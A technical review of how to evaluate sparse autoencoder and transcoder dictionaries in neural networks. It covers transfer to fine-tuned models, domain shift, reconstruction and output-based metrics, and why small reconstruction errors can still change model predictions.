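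### A fine-tuned model with a base model's dictionary

Developers usually train a base model on a large body of text and then fine-tune it, for instance to follow instructions. Dictionaries are often available only for the base model, so researchers apply them to the fine-tuned one. The two models have the same layers and widths, but the fine-tuned one may produce different activations.

*The L0 of the SAE does not quite match*, a 2024 forum post by ShayanShamsi, applied a Gemma Scope SAE for the base version of Gemma 2 9B to the instruction-tuned version. The SAE's label gave an average L0, the number of active features per token, of 68. The post counted the features with a value above 1 at each of 83 positions. The first position had 5,245, almost a third of the dictionary, while the others had between 56 and 155, with an average of about 105. Including the first position raises the average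 to 167, so that token accounts for most of the gap from 68. Without it, the average is still about 50% higher than the label's.

A reply from a Google account said this was expected because instruction-tuned models generally have larger activation norms, so more features cross their thresholds. The first position is probably BOS, although the post doesn't identify it, and its count of active features may have little to do with fine-tuning. Running the base model on the same prompt would show how much of the rise at the other positions comes from fine-tuning.

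The larger count is a reason to measure reconstruction on the tuned model rather than rely on the scores published for the base model. The dictionary may still be useful on the tuned model, and the reply linked to a post whose title says that SAEs "usually transfer" between base and chat models. The text matters as well as the weights, because chat prompts contain markers for each speaker's turn that may be rare or absent in the base dictionary's training data. Running plain text through both models isolates the effect of the weights, and then adding the chat format shows the effect of the markers.

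More recent measurements from robot control suggest that the layer matters too. Grant and colleagues compared two robot models built on the same 7-billion-parameter backbone. Developers had fine-tuned one to output actions as discrete tokens and the other to output continuous numbers. The researchers gave both models the same images and compared their average activations at each layer:

| Layers | Cosine similarity |
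|---|---|
| 0 | 0.970–0.989 |
| 1–15 | above 0.999 |
| 16–28 | 0.980–0.997 |
| 31 (last) | 0.917–0.938 |

A dictionary for a middle layer therefore looks more likely to transfer than one for the last layer. This evidence is indirect, though. Both models were fine-tuned, and the researchers didn't apply a dictionary from one to the other. Averaging the activations can hide differences between individual tokens. Cosine similarity also ignores length, and according to the Google reply, a change in length caused the extra features.

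### A change of robot and environment

Grant and colleagues found a clearer failure with dictionaries for X-VLA, one of their robot-control models. They trained the dictionaries on activations from the LIBERO benchmark and tested them on activations from a different environment, tasks with a simulated WidowX robot arm. At layer 0, explained variance (R²) was 0.99 on LIBERO and 0.34 on WidowX. By the middle of the network, the WidowX figure had fallen to zero or below.

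R² compares the dictionary's squared error with the squared error from replacing every activation with the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and the average scores 0. A negative R² means the dictionary does worse than the average. For example, take two activations with one number each, 9 and 11. Their average is 10, so using it for both gives a total squared error of 1 + 1 = 2. If a dictionary reconstructs them as 7 and 9, its total squared error is 4 + 4 = 8, and R² is 1 − 8/2 = −3.

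In this example, the dictionary reproduces the difference between the two activations exactly, but both reconstructions are too low by 2. So features can carry information about the new domain even when R² is negative. A negative R² does mean that the reconstruction is a poor substitute for the activation, and anyone who wants to use the features in that domain needs separate evidence that they still mean the same thing.

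We can't tell what caused the WidowX result. The camera images and the robot are different, and X-VLA also adds a separate set of learned prompt vectors for each data source, which alter the activations directly. Grant and colleagues call the dictionaries environment-specific, and they trained separate ones for the second environment.

A robot can also leave the training distribution without anyone changing the environment. For their tests on π0.5, the same researchers trained dictionaries only on activations from successful episodes. If a reconstruction error makes the arm miss an object, the next camera image shows a failed grasp, which those episodes may never have contained, and the dictionary then has to encode the resulting activations.

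### Telling the causes apart

The dictionary is best tested first under conditions where it ought to do well. The researcher can run the model it was trained on over text from its training dataset, using passages no longer than those in training and excluding the first position and padding. The reconstruction error and the number of active features can then be compared with the published values.

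If reconstruction fails on nearly all tokens and the hook is in the right place, preprocessing is the likely cause. To test for a missing scale factor, the researcher can multiply the inputs by a range of constants, divide the outputs by the same constants, and check whether one value returns both the error and the feature count to their expected values. To test for a centring mismatch, they can load the model with centring on and then off. To test for a precision problem, they can repeat the run in 32-bit.

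If this case passes, the next step is to change one condition at a time and record results separately for each position and text source, because an overall average could hide the pattern. A failure only at position 0 suggests a problem with a special token. A failure that starts near the training context length suggests a problem with context length, and one confined to one dataset or environment suggests a domain shift.

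Another useful check, which doesn't require the dictionary, is to measure how unusual the activations are. Grant and colleagues did this for activations they had injected into π0.5 from other tasks. They fitted a normal distribution to ordinary activations and used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a vector lies from the average relative to the usual spread in each direction. At one layer, the mean distance was 46.9 for injected activations and 18.0 for ordinary ones held out of the fit. These distances depend on the reference data. When they added the injected tasks to the fit, the distances were 32.9 and 20.0, respectively.

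Like a preprocessing error, a distribution problem can affect every token. In the Gemma counts, for example, most positions had more active features than expected, which a missing scale factor could also cause. Running the same code on the base model with ordinary text would distinguish the two. If the average returns to about 68 active features, the preprocessing is probably correct, and the cause lies in the fine-tuned model or its prompts.

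## Which measurements show that encoding and decoding work?

Once the hook is in the right place and the inputs have the right form, any remaining error comes from the dictionary. Researchers measure this error at the activation, by comparing the reconstruction with its target, and at the output, by comparing the model's predictions with and without the replacement. In the table, y is the target, ŷ is the reconstruction, and p and q are the next-token probabilities of the original and altered models.

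| Measure | Computation | Perfect value | Fault it detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | average of ‖y − ŷ‖² | 0 | any difference, in the activation's own units |
| Explained variance (R²) | 1 − squared error / variance around the mean | 1 | a reconstruction little better than the average activation |
| Cosine similarity | y·ŷ / (‖y‖ ‖ŷ‖) | 1 | wrong direction |
| Norm ratio | ‖ŷ‖ / ‖y‖ | 1 | wrong length |
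| L0 | average number of active features | none | a close reconstruction from a code that isn't sparse |
| Cross-entropy increase | loss with the reconstruction − original loss | 0 | worse prediction of the true next token |
| KL divergence | Σ p log(p/q) | 0 | any change in the predicted probabilities |
| Top-1 agreement | share of positions with the same top-scoring token | 100% | a change in the model's first choice |

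For a transcoder, y is the MLP's output in both the error and the denominators. Suppose a transcoder's squared error against MLP(x) is 2, the variance of MLP(x) is 4 and the variance of x is 40. The correct R² is 1 − 2/4 = 50%. A script adapted from SAE code might compute the error correctly but divide by the variance of x, which gives 1 − 2/40 = 95%.

### Squared error and explained variance

Mean squared error is good at ranking similar dictionaries on the same activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited the scores in SAEBench, a widely used evaluation suite. In one experiment, Chanin trained four close variants of an SAE design with three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores could distinguish differences between the variants from training noise, and four of those seven were the suite's core reconstruction measures. When Chanin compared four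 very different SAEs, squared error separated them more cleanly than any other score. Chanin also points out that a repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing, so these results only support trusting rankings by reconstruction quality.

The raw squared error is hard to interpret without that comparison. Multiplying every activation and reconstruction by 10 makes the squared error 100 times larger. Some code sums the squared differences over coordinates and other code averages them, which changes the result by a factor of 2,304 for Gemma 2 2B's residual stream. R² avoids both problems because it depends only on a ratio.

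R² has to divide the squared error by the variance around the mean. Some scripts divide by the average squared norm instead, which can make the result far too high if all the activations share a large common component. For example, if the mean activation has a squared norm of 100, the variance around it is 4 and the squared error is 2, the correct R² is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Dividing by the average squared norm, which is 104, gives about 0.98.

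```
uncentred:  1 − 2/104 = 98.1%
centred:    1 − 2/4   = 50%
```

A dictionary that ignored its input and always returned the mean would have a squared error of 4. It would score 96.2% on the uncentred measure and 0% on the centred one.

The order of averaging can also change R². Suppose half the tokens lie at a squared distance of 1 from the mean and have a squared error of 1, while the other half lie at a squared distance of 99 and have a squared error of 9. Averaging the errors and distances before computing R² gives 90%. Computing R² for each token and then averaging gives 45%, because the tokens near the mean score zero. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) computes the score per token and then aggregates it, so its figures may differ from those of a script that pools all tokens first.

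A few extreme tokens can dominate the pooled version. Suppose each passage has 128 tokens, and the first activation has a norm of 3,000 while the others have a norm of 100 and average to zero. A dictionary that reconstructs the first activation perfectly and returns zero for the rest still gets an R² of about 88%. *SAEBench* (2025) excludes beginning-of-sequence, end-of-sequence and padding tokens from all its evaluations, on the grounds that some SAEs were never trained on them. Excluding them also removes this distortion.

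Papers sometimes use the same metric name for different quantities, so a reported score is only useful together with its formula. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) defines "explained variance" as the error divided by the variance, so a dictionary with an R² of 90% would score 10%. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls the same ratio the fraction of variance unexplained, which is clearer. But it defines L0 as the proportion of zeros in the code, while most papers use L0 for the number of nonzero entries.

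### Direction and length

Cosine similarity ignores length and the norm ratio ignores direction, so they work best as a pair. Here are three faulty reconstructions of the activation (3, 4):

| Reconstruction | Squared error | Cosine similarity | Norm ratio | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.4, 3.2) | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| (4, 3) | 2 | 0.96 | 1 | 1.04 |
| (3, 0) | 16 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |

The top row shows the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes. The reconstruction has exactly the right direction, so a reader who saw only its cosine similarity would think it was perfect.

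In the bottom row the reconstruction is short for a different reason. It has the correct value along the first coordinate and lacks the second altogether, as happens when a dictionary has no feature for something in the activation. The last column distinguishes the two cases. It is a measure from Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who call it the relative reconstruction bias:

```
γ = average of ‖ŷ‖² / average of ŷ·y
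```

Dividing every reconstruction by γ gives the lowest squared error possible with a single rescaling. If γ is 0.8, the reconstructions are systematically too short, and making them 1.25 times longer would reduce the error. If γ is 1, no single rescaling would help.

With γ = 1, the average squared norm of the reconstructions equals that of the activations minus the squared error. An imperfect dictionary therefore produces reconstructions with somewhat smaller norms than the activations, even without shrinkage. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found that Gemma Scope reconstructions had about 10% smaller norms than the activations, although those SAEs have no L1 penalty. An unbiased dictionary would give roughly the same norm ratio, 0.9, if its squared error were 19% of the activations' squared norm, because 0.9² = 0.81. We therefore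 can't tell from the ratio alone whether Gemma Scope's SAEs shrink their features.

Correcting the length of an SAE's reconstructions doesn't repair a poor dictionary. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the directions of an L1-trained SAE for a one-layer language model and learned a new scale and offset for each feature. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the performance gap to their Gated SAE, so most of the gap came from worse encoder and decoder directions.

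A large common component inflates cosine similarity just as it inflates uncentred explained variance. In the earlier example, with a squared mean norm of 100 and a variance of 4, a reconstruction that always equals the mean would have a cosine similarity of about 0.98. Subtracting the mean from both vectors first gives a more informative comparison.

### The number of active features

Any of these scores can be perfect if the code doesn't have to be sparse. SAEBench includes a baseline built from principal component analysis, which re-expresses each activation along a new set of perpendicular axes. This baseline reconstructs activations perfectly, but it uses about as many active "features" as the activation has coordinates. So reconstruction scores are comparable only between dictionaries with a similar L0.

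Dictionary size matters too. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per token. It could reconstruct every possible activation perfectly by having a separate feature for each, but those features would reveal no structure.

L0 counts a feature with a value of 0.001 the same as one with a value of 50. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that ReLU SAEs tend to have many barely active features, which makes L0 sensitive to noise. Counting only the features above a small cutoff shows how many contribute noticeably to the reconstruction.

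### The rise in loss

Measures of reconstruction error computed on the activations weight every direction equally, but later layers are more sensitive to some directions than others, so errors of the same size can affect the output differently. Gurnee's 2024 post *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* reports that SAE errors changed predictions more than random errors of the same size. The effect on the output therefore has to be measured separately.

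The simplest measurement is the increase in cross-entropy loss when reconstructions replace the model's activations. If the loss rises from 2 to 3 (using natural logarithms), the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives the correct next tokens falls by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

Many papers instead report "loss recovered", which compares the increase with the damage from overwriting the activation with zeros:

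```
loss recovered = (L_zero − L_spliced) / (L_zero − L_original)
```

If zeroing raises the loss to 13, the score for this example is (13 − 3) / (13 − 2) = 90.9%, even though the loss has risen by half, from 2 to 3. The score is high because zeroing the residual stream almost destroys the model, so nearly any reconstruction scores well by comparison. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE scored 98.2% on this measure, yet using its reconstructions raised GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with about 10% of the pretraining compute.

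In an online discussion, one interpretability researcher objected that loss recovered alone doesn't show how good a reconstruction is. Readers also need the original loss and the loss with the activations zeroed, and papers don't always give them. The researcher also objected to treating loss as a linear scale. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 undoes far more training than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the one before. Expressing the damage as equivalent training compute, as Gao and colleagues did, would correct for this. Others agreed in principle but pointed out that the necessary scaling curves are hard to obtain, and that an SAE could be useful for a particular task despite a large loss of effective compute.

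The metric also makes different parts of a model incomparable. Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the losses after zeroing parts of Gemma 7B, whose original loss is 2.54. From their figures for layer 20, one can work out how the same rise of 0.1 would score at three sites:

| Site | Loss after zeroing | Loss recovered if the loss rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 19.59 | 99.4% |
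| MLP output | 2.69 | 31% |
| Attention output | 2.57 | −233% |

The damage to the model is identical in all three rows. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest replacing loss recovered with the raw increase in loss, which can be compared across sites in the same model. At a single site, the two measures always rank dictionaries in the same order, so either one works for a study that only compares SAEs at that site.

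### Zero and mean ablation

Ablation overwrites an activation with a fixed value to show what happens when the model gets no token-specific information. Zero ablation also removes the part that all activations have in common, which later layers may rely on. Mean ablation keeps that part by writing the average activation at every position.

A dictionary whose features never fire returns only its decoder bias, which is usually close to the mean activation and carries no information about the token. This dictionary would score about zero measured against mean ablation, but would still get credit for supplying the mean if measured against zero ablation. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore consider mean ablation the better baseline.

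Mean ablation can also fail as a baseline. For the attention output at layer 27 of Gemma 7B, the same researchers found that some SAEs "recovered" more than 100% of the loss. They used text that differed from Gemma's training data, and on that text, replacing the attention output with its mean lowered the loss. A score normalised by mean ablation would then have a negative denominator and would rise as the dictionary got worse. Reporting the raw losses for the original, the reconstruction and both ablations lets readers see that the baseline loss is below the original.

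### KL divergence and top-1 agreement

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the token that comes next. Suppose the original model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the altered model gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first token is correct, the loss doesn't change, but the KL divergence is 0.4 log 4 + 0.1 log ¼, or about 0.42, which shows that the prediction has changed. Increases and decreases in loss can also cancel across tokens, which can't happen with KL divergence because it is never negative.

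Researchers disagreed in another online exchange about whether this sensitivity is useful. One argued that a faithful reconstruction should preserve all the probabilities, which favours KL divergence over loss. Another doubted that researchers want an explanation for every difference. If the reconstruction makes the correct token less likely, the dictionary has probably lost something the model uses, but if it only moves probability among wrong tokens, the difference may be noise. The reply was that KL divergence weights each token by its original probability, so it mostly ignores tokens to which the original model gave very low probability. It also detects cases where the original model was confidently wrong and the altered one is wrong in a different way, which may well deserve an explanation.

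The disagreement is partly about the size of the noise. A researcher can estimate this by, for example, running the unmodified model at two numerical precisions and measuring the KL divergence between the outputs, since none of that divergence comes from a dictionary. SAEBench instead divides the KL divergence by the divergence after zero ablation and subtracts the result from one, as *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) describes, so its KL score has the same weakness as loss recovered.

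Top-1 agreement is easier to interpret but much coarser. In the example above, the first token stays on top, so agreement is perfect. But if the top token's probability falls from 0.51 to 0.49 and another token overtakes it, that position counts as a complete failure. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* uses this measure for image classification, with the original model's predictions as the correct answers. This is stricter than comparing the two models' accuracy, because two models that are both 80% accurate agree on only 60% of the images if they misclassify different ones.

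### Encoding the reconstruction again

None of these measures tests whether the code itself is stable. For an SAE, a researcher can encode an activation, decode the code, encode the result and compare the two codes:

```
z₁ = encode(x)
x̂  = decode(z₁)
z₂ = encode(x̂)
```

One test encodes a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction again and compares the new code with the original. The comparison can divide the number of features active in both codes by the number active in either, or compute R² between their values. The test has no direct equivalent for a transcoder, because its encoder takes the MLP's input, while its reconstruction approximates the MLP's output.

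The result matters whenever someone reads features from a vector that an SAE has already reconstructed. A researcher might set a feature to zero, write the decoded vector into the model, and encode that vector again to check that the feature is gone. If encoding it again changes the codes even without an edit, this check is weak evidence that the feature was removed.

Training doesn't guarantee a stable code, because the loss penalizes the difference between x̂ and x but not the difference between z₂ and z₁. Shrinkage alone can make z₂ differ from z₁. Suppose a single feature has a direction of length one and the L1 penalty lowers its value by 1. An activation of 5 encodes to 4, the reconstruction is 4, and this encodes to 3. An activation of 1.5 encodes to 0.5, and its reconstruction encodes to 0, so the feature disappears even though the SAE is doing what it was trained to do.

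Overlapping features can also replace one another when a reconstruction is encoded again. Suppose three features have directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.48, 0.64, −0.6), the encoder uses the same directions, and TopK keeps the two highest scores. For x = (5, 3, 3), the scores are 5, 3 and 2.52, so features 1 and 2 are active and the reconstruction is (5, 3, 0). Encoding that reconstruction gives scores of 5, 3 and 4.32, so feature 3 replaces feature 2. Feature 3's score rises because the third coordinate, which had lowered it by 1.8, is zero in the reconstruction.

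Better dictionaries reduce the ambiguity about which code produced a vector. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) modified TopK SAEs and found that the resulting dictionaries approximately satisfied restricted isometry. Under this condition, decoding roughly preserves the distances between sparse codes, so two very different codes can't produce nearly the same vector. The encoder still has to find the right code using only one matrix multiplication and a threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that finding the best sparse code exactly is computationally intractable and describe SAE encoders as weak approximations.

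A researcher can measure how much of the error comes from the encoder by keeping the decoder and searching for a better code with an iterative algorithm. Engels and colleagues did this for Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, holding the number of active features fixed. The unexplained variance fell by only 3 to 5%, so most of the error remained.

There is little evidence on the re-encoding test itself. One researcher sceptical of SAEs said in a forum comment that they behave wildly when given their own reconstructions, but gave no figures. Engels and colleagues passed reconstructions back through a Gemma Scope SAE to check a method for estimating sources of error. They don't report whether the second encoding matched the first.

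Related tests exist in other fields. *Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts enable reliable recovery of latent features from neural activity* (2023) measures "cycle consistency" in models of brain recordings, as the R² between the original hidden variables and those recovered from the model's output. A separately trained network recovers them, so the test shows whether the information survives decoding, but not whether the model's own encoder can retrieve it. *Déjà-VAE* (2026) measures how images change when dense autoencoders repeatedly encode and decode them. With the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion 2.1, an image generator, a standard quality score fell from 26.5 decibels after 5 cycles to 14.8 after 25, so the squared error grew roughly 15-fold. Errors can therefore accumulate over many cycles, but these autoencoders have no sparse code, and the figures don't predict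 how an SAE would behave after one cycle.

A stable code isn't proof of a good dictionary either. An SAE whose features never fire gives the same empty code every time.

### Reporting the results

The measurements should come from the text, layers and token positions that the analysis uses. SAEBench computes its core scores on web text in passages of 128 tokens. Engels and colleagues discarded the first 200 positions of each passage because earlier work had found early tokens easier to reconstruct. All the tokens in SAEBench's core evaluation fall within that range, so the scores may overstate how well reconstruction works on long prompts.

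Averages over tokens also need to be broken down, because a loss increase of 0.05 could mean a small change everywhere, or a rise of 5 on one token in a hundred and none on the others. If the analysis concerns the answer token of a question, only the error there and at the positions it draws on matters. Engels and colleagues also found that the tokens larger SAEs reconstruct poorly are mostly the same ones smaller SAEs do, so a bigger dictionary may improve the average without fixing the worst positions.

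A useful report gives, for each layer and range of positions:

- R², cosine similarity, norm ratio and L0, with their formulas
- the raw loss for the original model, the reconstruction, mean ablation and zero ablation
- KL divergence and top-1 agreement with the original model

No single score on these measures is good enough for every model and purpose. Reconstruction improves as the number of active features increases, so an SAE could meet any threshold by using more of them. The same R² is also harder to reach in some models. Gao and colleagues found that, with the number of active features fixed, larger language models needed larger SAEs to reach the same normalised error. And the same rise in loss represents more lost ability in a strong model than in a weak one.

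A more practical standard compares the change caused by the reconstruction itself with the size of the effect under study. Suppose that setting a feature to zero lowers the model's preference for one answer over another by 0.3, measured as a difference in their scores. If inserting the unedited reconstruction already moves that difference by 1.0, the replacement is too inaccurate for this experiment, even with an R² of 95%. The dictionary may be accurate enough with the same R² if the reconstruction moves the difference by only 0.01.

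## Why can a close reconstruction still change the model's output a great deal?

A reconstruction with a high R² can still have a sizable error. If R² is 95%, the squared error is 5% of the variance, so the error's typical length is √0.05, or about 22%, of the activation's typical distance from the mean. How much an error of that size changes the output depends on its direction, because later layers amplify some directions and are barely affected by others.

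### Direction and sensitivity

Let G be the part of the model after the hook, so that G(h) is the output for the activation h. As before, e = h − ĥ is the reconstruction error. If e is small, then

```
G(h) − G(ĥ) ≈ J e
```

J is the Jacobian, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with coordinate j of the activation h. J depends on h, so an error that is harmless at one token can be harmful at another.

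Take an activation with two coordinates and let J = diag(10, 0.1), which multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1:

| Error e | Length of e | Je | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (10, 0) | 10 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 0.1) | 0.1 |

The squared error is 1 in both rows, but the effect on the output differs a hundredfold.

Real activations have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, which makes random errors surprisingly mild. Suppose an activation has 768 coordinates, as in GPT-2 Small, and that the output is sensitive to only one of them. That coordinate has a factor of 10 and the other 767 have a factor of 0.1. For an error of length 1 in a random direction, the typical (root-mean-square) change in the output is

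```
√((10² + 767 × 0.1²) / 768) ≈ 0.37
```

An error of the same length that lies entirely on the sensitive coordinate changes the output by 10, or 27 times as much.

The approximation fails for large errors, because a model can respond suddenly once a value crosses a threshold. A researcher can check this by replacing h with h − te for several values of t between 0 and 1. While the approximation holds, halving t halves the change in the output scores and cuts the KL divergence to about a quarter, since KL grows with the square of a small change. If most of the change appears abruptly at some value of t, the Jacobian at h can't predict the effect of the full error.

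### How much a bound guarantees

A limit on the model's sensitivity turns a small reconstruction error into a guarantee about the output. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, assume that G never stretches a distance by more than a factor L, called its Lipschitz constant:

```
‖G(a) − G(b)‖ ≤ L ‖a − b‖     for all activations a and b
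```

They then prove that

```
completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error
```

All three errors are root-mean-square distances over a set of inputs. The reconstruction error is the distance between activations and their reconstructions. The fidelity error is the distance between the original outputs and those the model computes from the reconstructions. The completeness error is the lowest error any function could achieve when predicting the original output from the code z alone. It can't exceed the fidelity error, because the decoder followed by G is one such function.

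A perfect reconstruction therefore leaves the output unchanged. An imperfect one can change the output by at most L times the size of the reconstruction error. In the example with J = diag(10, 0.1), L is 10. This bound is exact for the error (1, 0), which changes the output by 10, but a hundred times too high for (0, 1), which changes it by 0.1.

Kůr and colleagues measured the gap between the fidelity error and the bound on ResNet-50, an image classifier, using five kinds of autoencoder, one of them sparse. When they placed the reconstruction just before the final layer, the error was about a quarter of the bound. When they placed it one step earlier, after the last block, the error was about a tenth of the bound. They give two reasons for the gap. Most of the reconstruction error lay in directions to which the rest of the network was insensitive, while L describes the most sensitive direction.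 After the earlier point, the network also averages over positions in the image, so errors at different positions partly cancelled.

In both tests, everything after the reconstruction was a linear function plus a constant, so the researchers could calculate L exactly. In a language model with a hook at a middle layer, many nonlinear layers follow the hook. Multiplying the limits for the separate layers gives a valid L, but for ten layers that each at most double a distance, that L is 1,024. A bound that loose has little practical use. It is easier and more informative to run the model on the reconstructions and measure the output.

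### SAE errors compared with random errors

Under the sensitivity argument, SAE errors could change the model's output more or less than the average error vector of the same length. Gurnee tested this in March 2024 on GPT-2 Small, using the open residual-stream SAEs, which have 32 times as many features as the activation has coordinates. The test used 2 million tokens in 128-token passages. The SAEs were trained on passages of the same length, so contexts longer than those in training can't explain the results.

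For each activation h, Gurnee measured the distance ε between h and its SAE reconstruction. The baseline replaced h with a random point at the same distance:

```
SAE replacement:   ĥ,               where ‖ĥ − h‖ = ε
random baseline:   h + ε r/‖r‖,     where r is a random vector with no preferred direction
```

The SAE reconstruction and the random point have the same squared error, so any difference in their effect on the output comes from the direction of the error. When Gurnee replaced the activations of every token at one layer, the SAE reconstructions gave an average KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times that of the random points, depending on the layer. The average rise in loss was also about 2 to 4 times as large. The whole distribution of KL values shifted, so the higher average wasn't due to a few extreme tokens.

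It makes sense that KL and loss agree, because the expected rise in loss would equal the KL divergence if the true next tokens followed the model's own probabilities. The difference in the output scores is smaller than the ratios suggest. For small changes, a KL ratio of 2.2 to 4.5 corresponds to score changes only about 1.5 to 2.1 times as large.

Gurnee ruled out two simple explanations. The first was the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes. Controls with matched vector norms showed that the difference in length did not cause the gap. But one commenter pointed out that correcting the overall length doesn't correct each feature. Suppose the right feature values are 5 and 1, and the penalty lowers each by 1. The result, (4, 0), points in a different direction from (5, 1), so no single rescaling can repair it. The commenter suggested repeating the test after fine-tuning a separate scale for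 each feature.

Gurnee also tested whether errors at different tokens might reinforce one another, since SAE errors at neighbouring tokens may be similar, while the random errors are independent and could partly cancel. Gurnee replaced the activation at token 32 alone and measured the predictions there and at the following tokens, averaging over 16,000 passages. The KL divergences were smaller, but the SAE's was still more than twice the random baseline's at tokens 32 and 33, except for layer 11 at token 33.

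The gap varies a lot between tokens. For several individual tokens at layer 6, Gurnee compared the SAE reconstruction with 500 random points at the same distance from the original activation. Many reconstructions had effects within the normal range for the random points, but many others changed the output far more. A token's gap correlated most strongly with its gap at other layers, so some tokens are consistently hard for these SAEs. The tokens with the largest average gaps looked rare, but token frequency did not correlate with the gap. Averages for rare tokens come from few examples, so they are more likely to be extreme in either direction.

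For SAEs on the attention heads' outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7, and the difference in norm explained more of it. Gurnee had expected a smaller effect, because the reconstruction replaces only one of the terms in the residual stream.

### Which baseline is fair?

Several researchers replied that random noise might be the wrong comparison, and one took the gap as tentative evidence in favour of the SAEs. A model can store more features than it has dimensions only if their directions overlap, so later layers need a way to ignore small interference, such as a threshold. A random error of length 1 in 768 dimensions typically changes the reading along any one direction by 1/√768, or about 0.04, which a threshold could filter out. An SAE that has found the right directions but slightly wrong values concentrates its error on a few features, where it is large enough to affect later layers.

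The commenter proposed testing this by slightly changing the values of the active features without changing how many are active, which should also do more damage than random noise of the same length. Gurnee found the argument plausible but incomplete, because it implies that SAE errors should nearly always be among the most harmful for their length, and many weren't.

Another reply suggested that SAEs leave out some features, so the model loses whole pieces of information instead of receiving slightly noisy versions of all of them. Gurnee thought something like this was likely. An L1 penalty discourages the SAE from representing a feature that is active on most tokens, so the SAE may drop it even though later layers use it. A better encoder can correct wrong values, but it can't supply a feature that the decoder lacks.

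The objection that researchers followed up most directly concerns the shape of activation space. Activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and the random baseline treats all directions alike. Engels and colleagues describe two follow-ups from 2024, by Heimersheim and Mendel and by Lee and Heimersheim, which found that the gap disappears with a different baseline. The new baseline moves the activation in the direction of the difference between two randomly chosen activations, a and b. At the same distance ε, the replacement is

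```
h + ε (a − b)/‖a − b‖
```

Subtracting b from a cancels the component that all activations share and leaves the directions in which real activations differ. Suppose 10 of 768 coordinates have a variance of 100 and the other 758 have a variance of 1. Those ten coordinates contain about 1.3% of the squared length of random noise, but 1,000/1,758, or about 57%, of the squared length of the difference between two activations. A model probably responds little to directions in which activations never vary, so an error along the difference between two activations is likely to affect the output more than random noise.

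The follow-ups weaken the claim that SAE errors are abnormal. They suggest that these errors do about as much damage as other errors of the same length that follow the natural variation of activations. But a reconstruction that produces a KL divergence of 0.2 does the same damage even if a fairer baseline also produces 0.2. Matching this baseline isn't obviously reassuring either, because the difference between two activations also reflects a difference in content between two tokens.

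The comparison can also depend on the size of the error. In a partial replication, one commenter matched the cosine similarity of the two replacements instead of their distance. At the layer 0 attention output of GPT-2 Small, random noise was much more harmful than the SAE reconstruction, with a KL divergence of about 2.6 against 0.46. The commenter thought both results were correct and that the large perturbation explained the difference. A baseline is therefore informative only at the error size that the SAE produces.

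Gurnee's result is compatible with the loose bounds on ResNet-50 because Gurnee compares SAE errors with random errors, while the bounds assume the worst possible error. In the 768-coordinate example, a random error changes the output by 0.37 and the worst error changes it by 10. An SAE error that changes the output by 0.75 would have about twice the effect of a random error but less than a tenth of the effect of the worst one.

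### Absent features, linear error and nonlinear error

Knowing that an error is harmful doesn't tell a researcher whether a larger dictionary would remove it. Engels and colleagues addressed this by studying the error vectors themselves. Their main analysis used Gemma Scope SAEs of different widths at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, all with about 60 active features per token. They split the error as follows:

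1. They collected about 247,000 activations h and the SAE's error e on each.
2. On 150,000 of these, they fitted the matrix B that best predicts the error from the activation. Bh is the linearly predictable part, and e − Bh is the nonlinear error. The remaining activations tested the fit.
3. They repeated this for wider and wider SAEs. The nonlinear error stayed roughly constant, while the total error fell along a curve that flattened out above it.
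4. They attributed the part that was still falling to absent features, meaning features that a wider SAE would learn. The part between the level where the curve flattens and the nonlinear error is linear error that remains even in a very wide SAE.

As a made-up example, suppose an SAE leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, the curve flattens at 22%, and nonlinear error accounts for 15%. Absent features then account for 8%, the remaining linear error for 7% and nonlinear error for 15%. Separating the first two requires extrapolating the curve to SAEs that nobody has trained and assuming that nonlinear error stays constant. That assumption held at middle layers but less clearly at others, where nonlinear error fell somewhat as the SAEs grew wider.

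An SAE's error can be partly predictable from the activation h. If the dictionary has no feature for a unit direction u, the error contains (u·h)u, a linear function of h. This fits Gurnee's suspicion that SAEs drop features that are active on most tokens.

Across the SAEs in the study, B explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vectors. The share was lower for wider SAEs and for those with more active features. In a 16,000-feature SAE at layer 20, the linear and nonlinear parts of the error were about equal in size. Shrinkage wasn't the main cause of the linear part, because it would make the predicted error point in almost the same direction as the activation, and the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.5.

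The squared length of the error was even easier to predict than its direction. A linear function of the activation explained 70% to 95% of the variance in squared length, so one could use it to flag tokens that the Gemma 2 9B SAEs were likely to reconstruct badly. It doesn't identify the tokens where the output will change most, because it doesn't measure how sensitive the model is to the error.

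Engels and colleagues then trained a new SAE on each part of the error from that 16,000-feature SAE. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error left about 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on the linear error. Its features also scored about five percentage points lower on an automated test of interpretability. The differences are modest, but they suggest that the nonlinear error contains fewer ordinary features that a larger dictionary could learn.

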